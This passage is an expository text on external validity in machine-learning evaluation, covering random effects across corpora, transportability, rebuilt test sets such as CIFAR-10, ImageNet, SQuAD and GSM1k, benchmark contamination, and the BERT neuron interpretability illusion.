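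The counties differ in more than affluence, and the original claim may have been wrong to begin with. Esterling and colleagues write such claims as "α causes β in γ", where γ is the conditions, and find exactly four ways for one to be false. The cause may be something other than α, such as the longer text on the enforcement postcards. The relationship may not be causal, if people who already planned to attend happened to get more of those postcards. The outcome may not be β, if the court recorded excused absences as successes. Finally, α may cause β, but not under the conditions γ.

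A claim that editing activations along the sentiment direction changes the model's classification can fail in the same four ways. Machine-learning researchers often assume that the conditions alone caused the failure and call the new data "out of distribution". Elangovan and colleagues object that the term has no formal definition for text, so almost any sample could qualify. They want researchers to rule out spurious cues in the original data before using the term.

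A researcher can separate some of the causes by changing one thing at a time. She could start by adding or deleting exclamation marks in the hotel reviews. If the probe's outputs change, the probe relies on the marks. If they don't, she can move the cut-off, relabel a sample or rebalance the classes, and see which change restores the score.

### Treating corpora as a sample

She may care less about why the probe failed on one corpus than about how well it will do on the next. The bounds for reserved splits don't cover this, because they treat items as the only source of variation. Suppose the probe's true accuracy varies across corpora, with a mean of 75% and a standard deviation of 8 points. Testing it on 10,000 reviews from one corpus gives its accuracy on that corpus with a standard error of about 0.4 points. But as an estimate of the mean over all corpora, the same score has a standard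 error of √(8² + 0.4²), or about 8 points. With only 100 reviews, that standard error would be 9.1 points, so the other 9,900 reviews would hardly improve the estimate.

If she can label only 1,000 reviews, she should take 100 from each of ten corpora rather than all of them from one, because this reduces the standard error of the mean from 8.1 points to 2.9.

Suppose she instead tests the probe on five large corpora, and the five scores average 75% with a standard deviation of 8 points. The standard error of the mean is 8/√5, or 3.6 points. To predict the score on a sixth corpus, she must also allow for that corpus's own deviation from the mean. The 95% prediction interval is

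75 ± 2.78 × 8 × √(1 + 1/5) = 75 ± 24 points,

where 2.78 comes from the *t* distribution with four degrees of freedom and allows for having estimated the spread from only five scores. The probe could therefore score anywhere from 51% to 99% on the sixth corpus. With twenty corpora and the same spread, the standard error would fall to 1.8 points but the interval would still be 17 points either side. Even with an unlimited number of corpora it would be about 16 points either side, because the corpora really do differ.

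The calculation assumes that all six corpora are independent random draws from one population. It also assumes that the scores are roughly normally distributed, which can't be quite right near 100%, and that each corpus is large enough for its sampling error to be negligible. The first assumption is the hardest to defend, because researchers tend to use the corpora that are easiest to download.

### Yarkoni's argument

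Psychologists have much the same problem with the materials they show people. In *The generalizability crisis*, Yarkoni (2020) argues that a verbal hypothesis and the statistical model used to test it must refer to roughly the same set of possible observations, and that in psychology they often don't. Researchers routinely treat subjects as a random effect, meaning as a sample from a larger population, and include the variation between people in their estimates of uncertainty. They seldom do the same for stimuli, tasks or research sites, although they clearly intend their conclusions to cover others. Yarkoni argues that this can dramatically inflate the rate of false positives and lead to sweeping claims with little connection to the statistics behind them.

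The inflation can be large even when stimuli differ only slightly. Suppose a researcher compares a neuron's activation on favourable and hostile texts. She writes five templates of each kind and fills each in 200 ways, which gives her 1,000 texts per class. The neuron does not respond to sentiment, but its average activation varies between templates with a standard deviation of 0.3, compared with 1 within a template. Templates then account for only about 8% of the variation between texts.

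A test that treats the 2,000 texts as independent puts the standard error of the difference between the classes at about 0.046. The correct figure is √(2 × (0.3²/5 + 1/1,000)), or about 0.195, because the differences between templates average out over only five templates in each class. The test therefore gives a significant result about 64% of the time instead of 5%. Writing more fillings would make this worse. Although the researcher may not think of templates she wrote herself as a sample, she should compare the five template averages in one class with the five in the other, just as she should treat each critic's average as a single item.

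One objection is that a random effect describes units drawn at random from a population, and nobody draws templates or corpora that way, so the model gives a precise answer about an imaginary population. The researcher wrote five templates that came to mind, and it isn't clear what population they could represent. If they resemble one another more than other texts do, the variation among them will understate the uncertainty, and the corrected test will still be too confident about texts in general. If she deliberately chose extreme examples, the variation will overstate the uncertainty.

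The objection is right about the calculation's limits, but it doesn't justify going back to the uncorrected test. Treating 2,000 texts as independent assumes that templates make no difference. That is a stronger assumption than treating the templates as a random sample, and her own data may contradict it. The volunteers in psychology experiments aren't a random sample of humanity either. A sensible compromise is to use the random effect to allow for the variation she has seen, and to argue separately that the claim extends to kinds of text she hasn't tried.

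### Choosing corpora on purpose

One way to make that separate argument is purposive variation, which means deliberately choosing corpora that differ in ways that might matter. It doesn't require random sampling, but it relies on a range assumption, that the result for the target corpus lies between the lowest and highest results among the corpora studied. If that assumption holds and the probe's true accuracy is above 50% on every corpus studied, it must be above 50% on the target too. The argument supports a conclusion about the direction of the result, here that the probe beats chance, but little about its size.

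If the probe beats chance at the 5% level on every corpus, the researcher can claim that it does so on all of them without correcting for multiple tests, because a single failure would have defeated the claim. If the probe fails on one corpus, a partial conjunction test can still support a claim about most of them. Suppose five corpora give *p*-values of 0.001, 0.002, 0.004, 0.01 and 0.30. To test whether the probe beats chance on at least four, she multiplies the fourth smallest value by two, the number of values from the fourth to the last. The result is 0.02, so she can claim success on at least four of the five. She can't claim success on all five, because that claim has a *p*-value of 0.30.

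The result then depends on which corpora the researcher chooses. The cue-reading probe would score well on five film websites where exclamation marks accompany praise, and its score on the complaints site would fall far outside the range of those five scores. A researcher who suspects the exclamation marks would learn more from one corpus where they accompany anger than from many more film sites like these. But she can only vary the cues she has thought of, so an unsuspected cue may be constant across all her corpora.

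### Transportability

A researcher may know how two populations differ and want to work out what to expect in the second. Pearl and Bareinboim (2015), in *External Validity*, call this problem transportability, which they define as a licence to transfer causal effects learned in experiments to a new population where only observational studies are possible. According to *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* (2013), earlier treatments of the problem had offered only verbal guidelines.

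The method starts from a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. To make this a selection diagram, the researcher adds a marker, called a selection variable, wherever the two populations may differ. She assumes that any variable without a marker arises in the same way in both. She then applies the do-calculus, a set of rules for rewriting expressions about interventions, in which do(*x*) means setting a variable to *x* instead of observing it. According to *The Do-Calculus Revisited* (2012), an effect is transportable if the rules can turn it into an expression where the selection variables appear only in terms without an intervention. She can estimate those terms by observing the new population and take the others from the original experiment.

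In the simplest case, the populations differ only in how common some characteristic *z* is, such as age. Writing *P* for the original population and *P\** for the new one, the effect on an outcome *y* is

*P\**(*y* | do(*x*)) = Σ *P*(*y* | do(*x*), *z*) *P\**(*z*),

where the sum runs over the values of *z*. In words, she takes the result for each age group from the experiment and weights it by the size of that group in the new population.

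The same formula can apply to an edit along the sentiment direction. Suppose the edit flips the model's classification of 80% of short film reviews and 30% of long ones. If 90% of the film reviews are short, the overall flip rate is 75%. If only 20% of the hotel reviews are short, the formula predicts a rate of 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 30% = 40%. A drop from 75% to 40% would not be evidence that the direction works differently in hotel reviews. The prediction assumes that no difference between the corpora other than review length affects how often the edit succeeds.

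*The Do-Calculus Revisited* also describes a case where adjustment is wrong. Two populations have the same age distribution, but age is unrecorded, and the recorded variable *z* depends on age differently in each. If *z* has no influence of its own on the outcome, the original effect carries over unchanged, and reweighting by *z* would introduce an error. For the sentiment edit, *z* might be a length category that the two sites define differently, so that the same review is "short" on one and "long" on the other. The figures look the same as in the previous example, so she needs to know how each site defined the category to choose the right formula.

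Pearl and Bareinboim stress that their procedures can decide whether transport is possible before anyone observes any data. But that decision depends on a correct diagram, and for a neural network the researcher may not know where the markers belong. Findley and colleagues doubt that any method can fully account for external validity. Interpretability researchers do have an advantage over most social scientists, because they can usually run the experiment on the second corpus too. They can then use the formula to test the diagnosis. If the edit flips 40% of the hotel reviews, the difference in length is enough to explain the drop, but if it flips only 15%, something else must be involved.

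### Populations, treatments, outcomes and contexts

A new study can differ from the original in more than its corpus. Social scientists commonly distinguish four dimensions of external validity, and each has a counterpart in claims about representations.

| Dimension | Original finding | What might not carry over |
|---|---|---|
| Populations | The direction separates favourable from hostile film reviews | Whether it separates hotel reviews |
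| Treatments | Copying in the value from an opposite review flips the classification | Whether setting the value to zero has a similar effect |
| Outcomes | The edit changes a one-word classification | Whether it changes the tone of a paragraph that the model writes |
| Contexts | The edit works in one network, with one prompt | Whether it works in another network, or in the middle of a conversation |

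A study that only fits a probe has no treatment, but the other three dimensions still apply. Findley and colleagues add mechanisms and time. Mechanisms matter for networks because an edit could flip the same share of film and hotel reviews but act through different later layers in each. Changing the prompt as well might then disrupt one route but not the other.

Whether a difference is one of population or context depends on the data as well as the subject. If the film corpus contains both short and long reviews, length is a population difference, since the researcher can measure the effect on each and reweight. If every film review is short, length becomes a difference in context, and she can't use the formula because she doesn't know the 30% flip rate for long reviews. To predict the result for hotel reviews, she would have to assume that the change of context affects the edit only through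 characteristics she has measured, and that she knows how the effect varies with them. Assigning edits at random within the film corpus can't justify that assumption, because all the reviews are still short.

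## Experiments that rebuilt a test set from scratch

The most careful experiments with fresh data measure the accuracy of whole classifiers rather than probes. Researchers take a well-known test set, repeat each step of its collection as closely as they can, and score existing models on the new items. If the new set matches the original, each model should score about the same on both, but scores are usually lower on the new one.

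### CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

In 2018, Recht and colleagues rebuilt the test set of CIFAR-10. The pictures in CIFAR-10 come from Tiny Images, a collection of 80 million 32-by-32-pixel pictures that its makers gathered by entering about 75,000 nouns into search engines. The CIFAR-10 team paid students to pick out pictures for ten classes, such as airplane and cat. Recht and colleagues traced each CIFAR-10 picture back to its search word and kept the 25 most common words in each class, which account for over 95% of CIFAR-10. Matching the words mattered because some classes have odd contents; the most common word in the airplane class, for instance, is "stealth bomber".

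One member of the team then took the students' role, looked through the CIFAR-10 pictures for each word, and chose similar ones from the rest of Tiny Images. A second member took the original researchers' role and removed unclear pictures from the roughly 9,000 candidates. The team sampled about 2,000 pictures in the original proportions and ran no classifier on them until the set was complete, so the set was fresh and untouched.

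All 30 models tested did worse on the new pictures. The best model's accuracy fell from 97.1% to 93.0%, and standard networks of the ResNet and VGG types fell from about 93% to about 85%. But few models moved more than three places in the ranking. Small improvements also carried over to the new pictures, and some grew. Cutout, a training method that blanks out part of each picture, added 0.12 points to one network's score on the old test set and about 1.5 points on the new one.

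Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, added some newer CIFAR-10 models and repeated the exercise for ImageNet, a much larger collection with 1,000 classes. They took new photographs from Flickr, the original source, using only those uploaded around the same time as the originals. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, selected the photographs that showed a given class of object from grids of 48. At least ten workers judged each photograph, and the share who selected it is its selection frequency. The grids included some original ImageNet photographs, so the team could estimate the spread of selection frequencies in the original set and sample ten new photographs per class to match it.

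| | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Source of new pictures | Tiny Images | Flickr |
| Annotators | Two of the researchers | Mechanical Turk workers |
| New pictures | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| Models tested | About 30 | At least 65 |
| Drop in accuracy | 3 to 15 points | 11 to 14 points |
| Best model on the old set | 98.4% to 95.5%, still first | 82.9% to 72.2%, now third |
| Points on the new set per point on the old | 1.69 | 1.11 |

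Selection frequency strongly affected accuracy. The team built two more ImageNet test sets from the same pool, one from photographs that at least 70% of workers had selected and one from the ten most-selected photographs in each class. Relative to the original test set, average accuracy fell by 11.8 points on the matched set and 3.2 points on the 70% set, but rose by 2.1 points on the top-ten set. All three new sets contained correctly labelled photographs from one source, yet the choice between them changed accuracy by about 14 points, which is about the gap between the best and worst convolutional networks in the study, excluding AlexNet and a few models of similar accuracy.

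### Three parts of a drop

Recht and colleagues split the drop into three parts. Let *S* be the original test set and *S′* the new one, and let *D* and *D′* be all the items that each collection process could have supplied. Writing *A* for a model's accuracy,

*A*(*S*) − *A*(*S′*) = [*A*(*S*) − *A*(*D*)] + [*A*(*D*) − *A*(*D′*)] + [*A*(*D′*) − *A*(*S′*)].

The first bracket is the adaptivity gap, the amount by which repeated tuning on the old test set has inflated the score. The second is the distribution gap, caused by differences between the two collection processes. The third is the sampling gap (the paper calls it the generalization gap), caused by chance in drawing the new items.

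The design can bound only the sampling gap. None of the models influenced the choice of new items, so ordinary statistics apply, and with 10,000 photographs chance should move a score by no more than about one point. A drop of 11 points must therefore come mostly from the adaptivity and distribution gaps. But both contain *A*(*D*), which nobody can measure, so a single model's drop could come entirely from either gap or from any mixture of the two.

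Comparing many models helps show whether tuning on the old test set caused the drops, because later models have had more of it. If tuning had inflated their scores, they should have lost more than the earlier models, and progress on the new set should have levelled off. Instead, each extra point on the old CIFAR-10 test set corresponded to 1.69 extra points on the new one. Recht and colleagues concluded that the drops came mainly from the distribution gap between the two sets.

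A uniform rise in difficulty would produce much the same slope as the observed 1.69, so the slope alone doesn't show that recent models are more robust. In a simple model from Recht and colleagues, each network has a level of skill and each picture a level of difficulty. If difficulty varies equally in both test sets, a harder set lowers every network's accuracy by the same amount on the probit scale, which expresses accuracy in standard deviations (50% is 0, 84% is 1 and 97.7% is 2). A shift of 0.45 fits the CIFAR-10 results closely. It predicts that networks with old scores of 98.4%, 93.5% and 88.5% will get 95.5%, 85.6% and 77.3% on the new set, and they got 95.5%, 85.2% and 77.5%. The best network may have lost the fewest points only because it started closest to 100%. The argument against a growing adaptivity gap still holds, because later networks didn't lose more than a uniform shift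 would explain.

That argument can't rule out an adaptivity gap of the same size in every model, as Recht and colleagues acknowledge. Detecting one would require a random half of the original collection that had been hidden for several years, and they knew of no such half for either dataset. Competitions on the website Kaggle come closer to this design. Contestants see their scores on one holdout set throughout, and a second set, used only once, decides the final ranking. If the two sets are random parts of the same data, the distribution gap is zero and only adaptivity and chance can make the scores differ. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* compared the two rankings in each competition, so its finding of little overfitting is more direct evidence that the adaptivity gap is usually small. However, a single competition gives people less opportunity to overfit to a test set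 than a decade of research on CIFAR-10 did.

### Matching on a noisy score

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced most of the ImageNet drop to the step meant to make the two sets equally difficult. Ten workers can only estimate a photograph's true selection frequency, the share of all such workers who would select it. Photographs with high estimates tend to be ones whose workers happened to be generous, so a second group would usually select them less often, an effect called regression to the mean.

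Suppose the photographs in the Flickr pool have a mean selection frequency of 0.5 and the estimates have a reliability of 0.6, meaning that 60% of the variation in them reflects real differences between photographs. For a photograph with an observed frequency of 0.8, the expected true value is

0.5 + 0.6 × (0.8 − 0.5) = 0.68.

An original ImageNet photograph with the same observed frequency regresses towards a higher mean, because the original photographs had already passed one round of selection. If that mean is 0.7 and the reliability is the same, the expected true value is 0.7 + 0.6 × (0.8 − 0.7) = 0.76. The new photograph is therefore harder on average, even though both have the same observed frequency.

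More annotators would reduce the problem without removing it. In a simplified model by Engstrom and colleagues, some photographs in the matched set are distributed like the originals and the rest like the unfiltered pool. With their illustrative values, the share distributed like the originals would be 71% with ten annotators per photograph and 91% with forty.

Recht and colleagues found average selection frequencies of 73% for the new photographs and 71% for the originals, which suggested that the new set was slightly easier. But they used the same judgements to choose the new photographs and to check them, a form of circular analysis. Engstrom and colleagues collected 40 new judgements per photograph and got averages of 80.7% for the new set and 85.2% for the original. They attribute the higher figures for both sets mainly to stricter screening of workers.

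They also reanalysed the original judgements to show that the change in procedure hadn't created the difference. When they matched the sets using five annotators per photograph instead of ten, the accuracy drop grew from 12 to 14 points, as regression to the mean predicts. They also held back some judgements from the matching. The judgements used for matching overstated selection frequency by two to three points relative to the rest.

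The team then estimated what the drop would have been if the true selection frequencies had matched. Reweighting the new photographs by the 40-annotator scores reduced it from 11.7 points to 5.7. Those scores are still noisy, so the team applied the jackknife, which estimates the remaining bias by leaving out one annotator at a time, and got 4.6 points. A statistical model of the true frequencies gave 3.6 points, plus or minus 1.5. This last correction removes about 70% of the drop. It also lowers the slope from 1.13 to 1.01, so there is no longer clear evidence that better ImageNet models gained more on the new set than on the old.

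Engstrom and colleagues can't say what accounts for the remaining 3.6 points. Some workers select more photographs than others whatever the photographs show, and the statistical model doesn't account for this. Two groups of workers, years apart, also approved the original photographs, while only the second group approved the new ones. A real distribution gap or some adaptive overfitting may also contribute. The classifiers still do worse on photographs that fewer people recognise, so these results don't show that they are robust. The correction also doesn't explain the drop on CIFAR-10, where the team matched search words instead of annotators' scores.

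A researcher testing a sentiment probe could make the same mistake. Suppose she asks three people to rate how positive or negative some new reviews are, then keeps those whose ratings match those of the strongly worded reviews in her original corpus. If most reviews in the new pool are mild, the ones she keeps will tend to be milder than their ratings suggest, and the probe may do worse on them for that reason alone. She could check for this by having new raters score both sets after the matching.

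### Rebuilding a question-answering test from four sources

Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020), in *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, built four new test sets for the Stanford Question Answering Dataset (SQuAD), a test of reading comprehension. In SQuAD, crowdworkers write questions about paragraphs from Wikipedia, and a model has to find the answer in the paragraph. One new set came from other Wikipedia articles, and the other three came from *New York Times* articles, Reddit posts and Amazon product reviews. Miller and colleagues used the same instructions, worker requirements and data cleaning for all four and matched the length of the paragraphs to the original, so the main difference between the sets was the source of the text.

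The researchers scored over 100 existing models by F1, which measures the overlap between the words in a model's answer and those in a reference answer. To see whether the new questions were simply harder, some of the researchers practised on 500 questions and then answered about 1,000 from each set.

| Source of new test set | Average drop for models | Drop for humans |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 1.5 points | 2.7 points |
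| *New York Times* | 3.8 points | 0.1 points |
| Reddit | 14.0 points | 2.9 points |
| Amazon reviews | 17.4 points | 3.0 points |

The small drop on new Wikipedia articles suggests that both the adaptivity gap and the effect of repeating the collection were small. The slope on this set was 0.92, so better models tended to lose slightly more. Adaptation to the old test would produce this pattern, but a more likely explanation is that the new reference answers were a little less consistent, which would limit high scorers most. Humans, who had not been tuned to the old test, lost 2.7 points, exactly as much as the best model, XLNet.

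Scores fell only slightly when the collection was repeated on Wikipedia, so the much larger drops on Reddit and Amazon must come mainly from the text. Miller and colleagues couldn't identify what about the text caused them. They tried to predict the drops from answer types, the difference in grammatical structure between question and passage, and the kind of reasoning required, but these explained little or nothing. Training on more datasets helped some models, including Delphi, which beat all the SQuAD models on Reddit and Amazon but remained well below the humans. Many other models trained on the same mixture gained little.

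The models' rankings changed less than their scores. Original scores accounted for 99% of the variation between models on the new Wikipedia set and 89% on the Amazon set. Individual models could still depart from the trend. XLNet fell from first place to fifth on Amazon and lost nearly 10 points on the *New York Times* set, far more than models with similar original scores.

### Fresh questions for language models

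The image classifiers learned from a fixed training set, and their developers saw only scores on the test set. Large language models learn from text scraped from the internet, which may contain the test questions and their answers. To look for the effects of this, Zhang, Da and colleagues commissioned 1,205 new problems for *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), in the style of GSM8K, a popular test of school arithmetic. People wrote all of them without help from a language model, and the team kept the new set, GSM1k, private.

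The team checked that the new problems matched the old ones using tests that had played no part in choosing the problems. People who tried to pick the one new problem out of five succeeded 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Under time pressure, they solved slightly more of the new problems than of the old ones. GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, whose training data predate GSM8K, also did about equally well on both sets. Their adaptivity gap is zero, so any difference between their two scores would reflect the distribution gap, although models this weak may solve too few problems to reveal one.

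Scores fell by up to 8%. Most models in the Phi and Mistral families did worse on the new problems, as did several lesser-known models near the top of a public leaderboard, some of them substantially. The leading models of the time, including GPT-4, Claude and Gemini, showed little or no drop. On CIFAR-10, by contrast, all the models lost accuracy in a regular pattern. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8K tended to have larger drops, with a squared rank correlation of 0.36, which suggests that some had partly memorised it. A ranking can't be fully trusted when some of the models were trained on the questions. Memorisation didn't account for all of the models' success, since Phi-2 lost 6% and still solved over half of the new problems.

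Several studies from 2025 and 2026 have reworded existing questions, which is cheaper than commissioning new ones. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) reports that models ranked in largely the same order on paraphrased questions, but that their original scores may overstate their ability. *Position* (2025) found some reversals among seven small models. On one task, a smaller Qwen model and a smaller Gemma model each beat a larger model from the same family on the original questions but lost to it on reworded ones. We would expect the larger models to do better, so a changed ranking may be an improvement.

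A reworded question is only partly fresh, because it keeps the original facts and answer. A model that has memorised the answer may still recognise the question, and a clumsy paraphrase may lower a score for reasons unrelated to memory. *LastingBench* (2025) tested for memorisation more directly by changing questions to contradict the originals. On one dataset, Claude 3 Haiku still gave the original answer to 40% of the altered questions. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) found that sensitivity to rewording correlates with the level of contamination, and concluded that scores reflect both memorisation and generalisation.

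A language model can also write entirely new questions. *Grounding Synthetic Data Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora* (2025) compared such questions with human-written ones. When Llama 4 Maverick wrote the questions, models ranked similarly on both sets, with a rank correlation of 0.923. In another case, GPT-4.1 mini wrote questions so easy that every model scored near 100%, and the correlation between accuracies on the two sets was only 0.276. New questions can therefore fail to measure anything useful, which is why the human checks on GSM1k matter.

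In these studies, as in the image experiments, models' rankings usually change less than their scores. But new questions of the same type can't reveal every kind of inflated score. *How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat on Evaluation?* (2025) distinguishes contamination, where the test items are in the training data, from biased overtraining, where developers train heavily on the type of task in the test. A model overtrained on short arithmetic problems would also do well on newly written ones, and its advantage might disappear only on a different type of mathematical test.

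Rankings agree less between tests with separate origins. *Benchmark^2* (2026) compared five reasoning tests using Kendall's tau, which measures how consistently two tests order pairs of models. Tau between DROP and the other four ranged from 0.56 for CommonsenseQA to 0.85 for BBH. If there are no ties, DROP orders about 78% of model pairs the same way as CommonsenseQA and about 93% the same way as BBH. Unrelated rankings would agree on about half.

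### What a benchmark score predicts

Benjamin Recht argues from the rebuilt test sets that benchmarks are extremely hard to overfit, but that performance on new data can't be predicted from them. *Line Goes Up?* (2025) disputes the first claim for language models. It argues that developers fit their models' design and training to particular benchmarks, just as coaching people on parts of an IQ test raises their scores but makes those scores worse predictors of other abilities. The uneven drops on GSM1k support this objection for some models, but the leading models' small drops show that it didn't apply to all of them, at least in 2024.

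The first conclusion also depends on the size of the test set, because luck inflates the best of many scores more when there are fewer items. ImageNet has thousands of test photographs, so its resilience offers little reassurance to a researcher who picks the best of many probes on 100 reviews.

One reply to the second conclusion is that a test set does predict performance if it closely matches the conditions of use. A company can keep adding recent customer data to its test set and moving older items into the training set. If its customers change slowly, this month's score should predict next month's accuracy well. The SQuAD results are consistent with this, because the original scores predicted performance on new Wikipedia articles well. Engstrom and colleagues' correction also supports the reply. It suggests that the large ImageNet drop came mostly from a failure to match the original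 set, which would make the drop weaker evidence about well-matched sets.

The reply works for a known and stable source, but Recht's warning still applies to sources that nobody has tested. The drops of 3.8 points on the *New York Times* and 17.4 on Amazon reviews would have been hard to predict before Miller and colleagues collected their data. With that data, someone could use the regular relationship between old and new scores to estimate how another SQuAD model would do on Amazon reviews. Liao, Taori and Schmidt (2022), in *Why External Validity Matters for Machine Learning Evaluation*, recommend evaluating models on several datasets and measures, and limiting claims to what those support. Even a stable ranking may not predict how models perform on other tasks. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) therefore uses 23 models to test first whether revising a commonsense test changes the ranking,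 and then which version better predicts performance on other tasks.

### Accuracy and representations

All of these experiments measured outputs, and very different representations can produce the same outputs. According to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), the best methods now reach about 99.87% accuracy on MNIST, a test of recognising handwritten digits, which is about 13 errors in 10,000 test images. Two networks with this score must give the same answer for nearly every image, but one might encode individual strokes and the other the overall outline.

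Rebuilding the test set wouldn't necessarily reveal whether a network detects ships or the water around them. If almost every ship in Tiny Images is on water, a network that detects water will recognise ships in both the old and new CIFAR-10 test sets and keep its place in the ranking. A researcher who had labelled one of its neurons a "ship neuron" would see it respond as expected to the new pictures. To discover the mistake, she would need pictures of ships in dry dock or of water without ships. Finding out whether two networks that look similar on one corpus also look similar on another requires comparing their activations on both.

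## The same model examined on several corpora

A researcher can test whether a claim about a network's activations depends on the corpus by leaving the network unchanged and repeating the analysis on other inputs. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues did this with the language model BERT in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021). They studied whether single neurons in its last layer stand for concepts people can recognise, and their early results on one corpus suggested that many do.

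### Neuron 221

The team ran 624,712 sentences from four corpora through BERT without further training. The corpora were questions from Quora, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, a random sample of Wikipedia, and sentences from online novels. BERT adds a marker to the start of every input, and the team used the marker's 768 activations in the last layer to represent the whole sentence. To interpret a neuron, they read the ten sentences that activated it most in a given corpus.

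On the Quora questions, neuron 221 seemed to respond to song titles. The sentences that activated it most were questions about the meaning of songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and Tears for Fears. On the question-answering passages, its top sentences opened with a date and described an event, such as an RAF pilot ramming a German bomber in September 1940. In the novels, its top sentences described characters taking things out of a briefcase, a pocket or a coat. Each set looks coherent, so a researcher who had used only one corpus would have had no reason to doubt her interpretation.

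To see how common such patterns were, the team compared three kinds of ten-sentence sets: the top sentences for a randomly chosen neuron, the top sentences for a random direction, and sentences drawn at random from a corpus. Two annotators judged whether each set had a pattern. They knew which corpus the sentences came from, but not whether the set was a random draw.

| How the team chose the ten sentences | Number judged | Both annotators saw a pattern | Neither did | They disagreed |
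|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest activations of a neuron | 25 | 80% | 12% | 8% |
| Highest scores along a random direction | 33 | 82% | 0% | 18% |
| At random | 29 | 14% | 48% | 38% |

People found a pattern in 14% of the random sets, so they sometimes see patterns in arbitrary sentences, especially when a corpus covers few topics. That doesn't account for the 80% found for neurons. The samples are small, but the 95% intervals, about 61% to 91% for the neurons and about 6% to 31% for the random sets, don't overlap. The neurons' patterns were also stronger, covering an average of 6.8 of the ten sentences, compared with 5.1 for the random sets that had a pattern.

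Random directions produced coherent lists of top-activating sentences as well as neurons did. Such a list is therefore poor evidence that a neuron has a special role, because nearly any weighted combination of activations produces one.

After merging descriptions that meant the same thing, the team counted an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across the four corpora. This figure is less certain than the 80% because it isn't clear how many neurons the annotators saw on all four corpora. The totals for the separate corpora add up to 25 neurons and 33 directions, so each judgement seems to concern a single corpus.

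### Why almost any direction looks meaningful

A random direction can seem to detect a topic. Suppose a corpus covers 100 topics with 1,000 sentences each, and the network gives sentences on the same topic similar activations. Suppose also that, along a random direction, the topics' average scores have a standard deviation of 1 and the sentences within each topic have a standard deviation of 0.3. The highest topic average will be about 2.5 and the next about 2.1. About ten sentences on the highest-scoring topic will score above 3.2, but only about one in 5,000 sentences on the next topic will. The ten highest-scoring sentences in the corpus will therefore nearly all share a topic. On a corpus with other topics, the top sentences will nearly all share a different one.

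Bolukbasi and colleagues found signs of this in BERT. A linear classifier could tell with high accuracy which of the four corpora a sentence came from based on its activations, so the corpora occupy largely separate regions of activation space. The team also compared each neuron's ten highest activations between pairs of corpora. In 62% of cases, all ten top sentences from one corpus activated the neuron more than any sentence in the other corpus did. Pooling the corpora would therefore often hide the disagreement, because a single corpus would supply all ten top sentences.

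The team then tested whether a direction's top sentences come from one neighbourhood. They compared the similarities among the top sentences with the similarities between each top sentence and its nearest neighbours. The overlap between the two distributions, on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged 0.026 for directions that the annotators found meaningful and 0.010 for the rest. The difference is statistically significant (*p* = 0.0004), and the team concluded that the patterns arise primarily from local geometry. But both averages are close to zero, so they are better evidence that neighbourhoods contribute to the patterns than that neighbourhoods are the main cause.

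Unusual sentences also contribute to the illusion. One Quora question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was among the top sentences for 56 neurons, and the 1% of questions furthest from the others supplied 48% of all top places. But the illusion persisted when the team left out the most distant 1%, or even 10%. Some of the patterns may also depend on the annotator, since the most generous of the six reported nearly three times as many per direction as the strictest.

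### Local, dataset-level and global concepts

Bolukbasi and colleagues distinguish three ways a network might arrange sentences about a concept such as mathematics. If mathematics is a local concept, sentences about it form clusters, but no direction leads steadily towards more of them. If it is dataset-level, such a direction exists, but only within the region that one corpus occupies. If it is global, moving along the direction leads to more mathematics from any starting point. The claim that neuron 221 encodes song titles is global, but the Quora questions alone could support at most a dataset-level claim.

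The team used words as stand-ins for dataset-level and global concepts. For each neuron, they divided a corpus's sentences into five equal groups by activation and counted how often each of 915 fairly common words occurred in each group. A word had a trend if its frequency rose or fell at every step from one group to the next. Five frequencies can be ordered in 120 ways, and only two of these are trends, so chance alone would produce a trend 1.7% of the time.

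| Where the trend had to appear | Share of neuron–word pairs |
|---|---|
| One corpus | 22.7% to 29.6% |
| Two corpora | 7.4% to 10.9% |
| Three corpora | 3.0% to 4.2% |
| All four corpora | 1.9% |

Only about one in fourteen of the trends in a typical corpus appeared in all four corpora. A researcher who found in one corpus that a word becomes more frequent as a neuron's activation rises would usually be wrong to expect the same in other corpora.

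The 1.9% is nevertheless good evidence that some global directions exist. Of the words with a trend in all four corpora, more than four-fifths moved the same way every time, compared with the one in eight expected if the trends were unrelated. The words with the most of these consistent trends were mostly very common ones, such as "can", "is", "was" and "they", along with the quotation mark. This may mean that BERT represents grammar and style more uniformly than subject matter. But counts are also more reliable for common words, so a real trend in a rarer word could easily miss one of the steps.

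The study covers only one model and one way of representing a sentence, and the team looked at earlier layers only informally. It also can't rule out that neuron 221 responds to a broader property shared by songs, dated events and briefcases that no annotator thought to name. Or the neuron may respond to several unrelated things, in which case each description is correct but incomplete.

### What the top inputs leave out

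Judging an explanation of a neuron by the neuron's top inputs has another problem, which adding more corpora won't fix. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) showed that this method measures only the explanation's recall, the share of strongly activating inputs that fit it. The method ignores inputs that fit the explanation but don't activate the neuron.

Their example is a neuron that is active for two pictures of dogs and one of a cat, but not for pictures of a bear, a monkey or a flamingo. Recall, the share of activating pictures that fit the explanation, is 100% for both "pet" and "animal", although "animal" is too broad. Precision, the share of pictures fitting the explanation that activate the neuron, is 50% for "animal" but 100% for both "pet" and "dog", although "dog" is too narrow. Intersection over union (IoU) divides the number of pictures where the neuron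 is active and the concept is present by the number where at least one of these is true. It is 100% only for "pet", so it avoids both errors.

The team used this idea to build two tests of evaluation measures. They took explanations known to fit a neuron well and either deleted half of the concept's labels at random or roughly doubled their number by adding random ones. A sound measure should give the altered labels a lower score. The team tried 18 measures on neurons from vision and language models, and five passed both tests: correlation, cosine similarity, IoU, F1 score, and the area under the precision-recall curve. Adding labels never lowered recall for any neuron.

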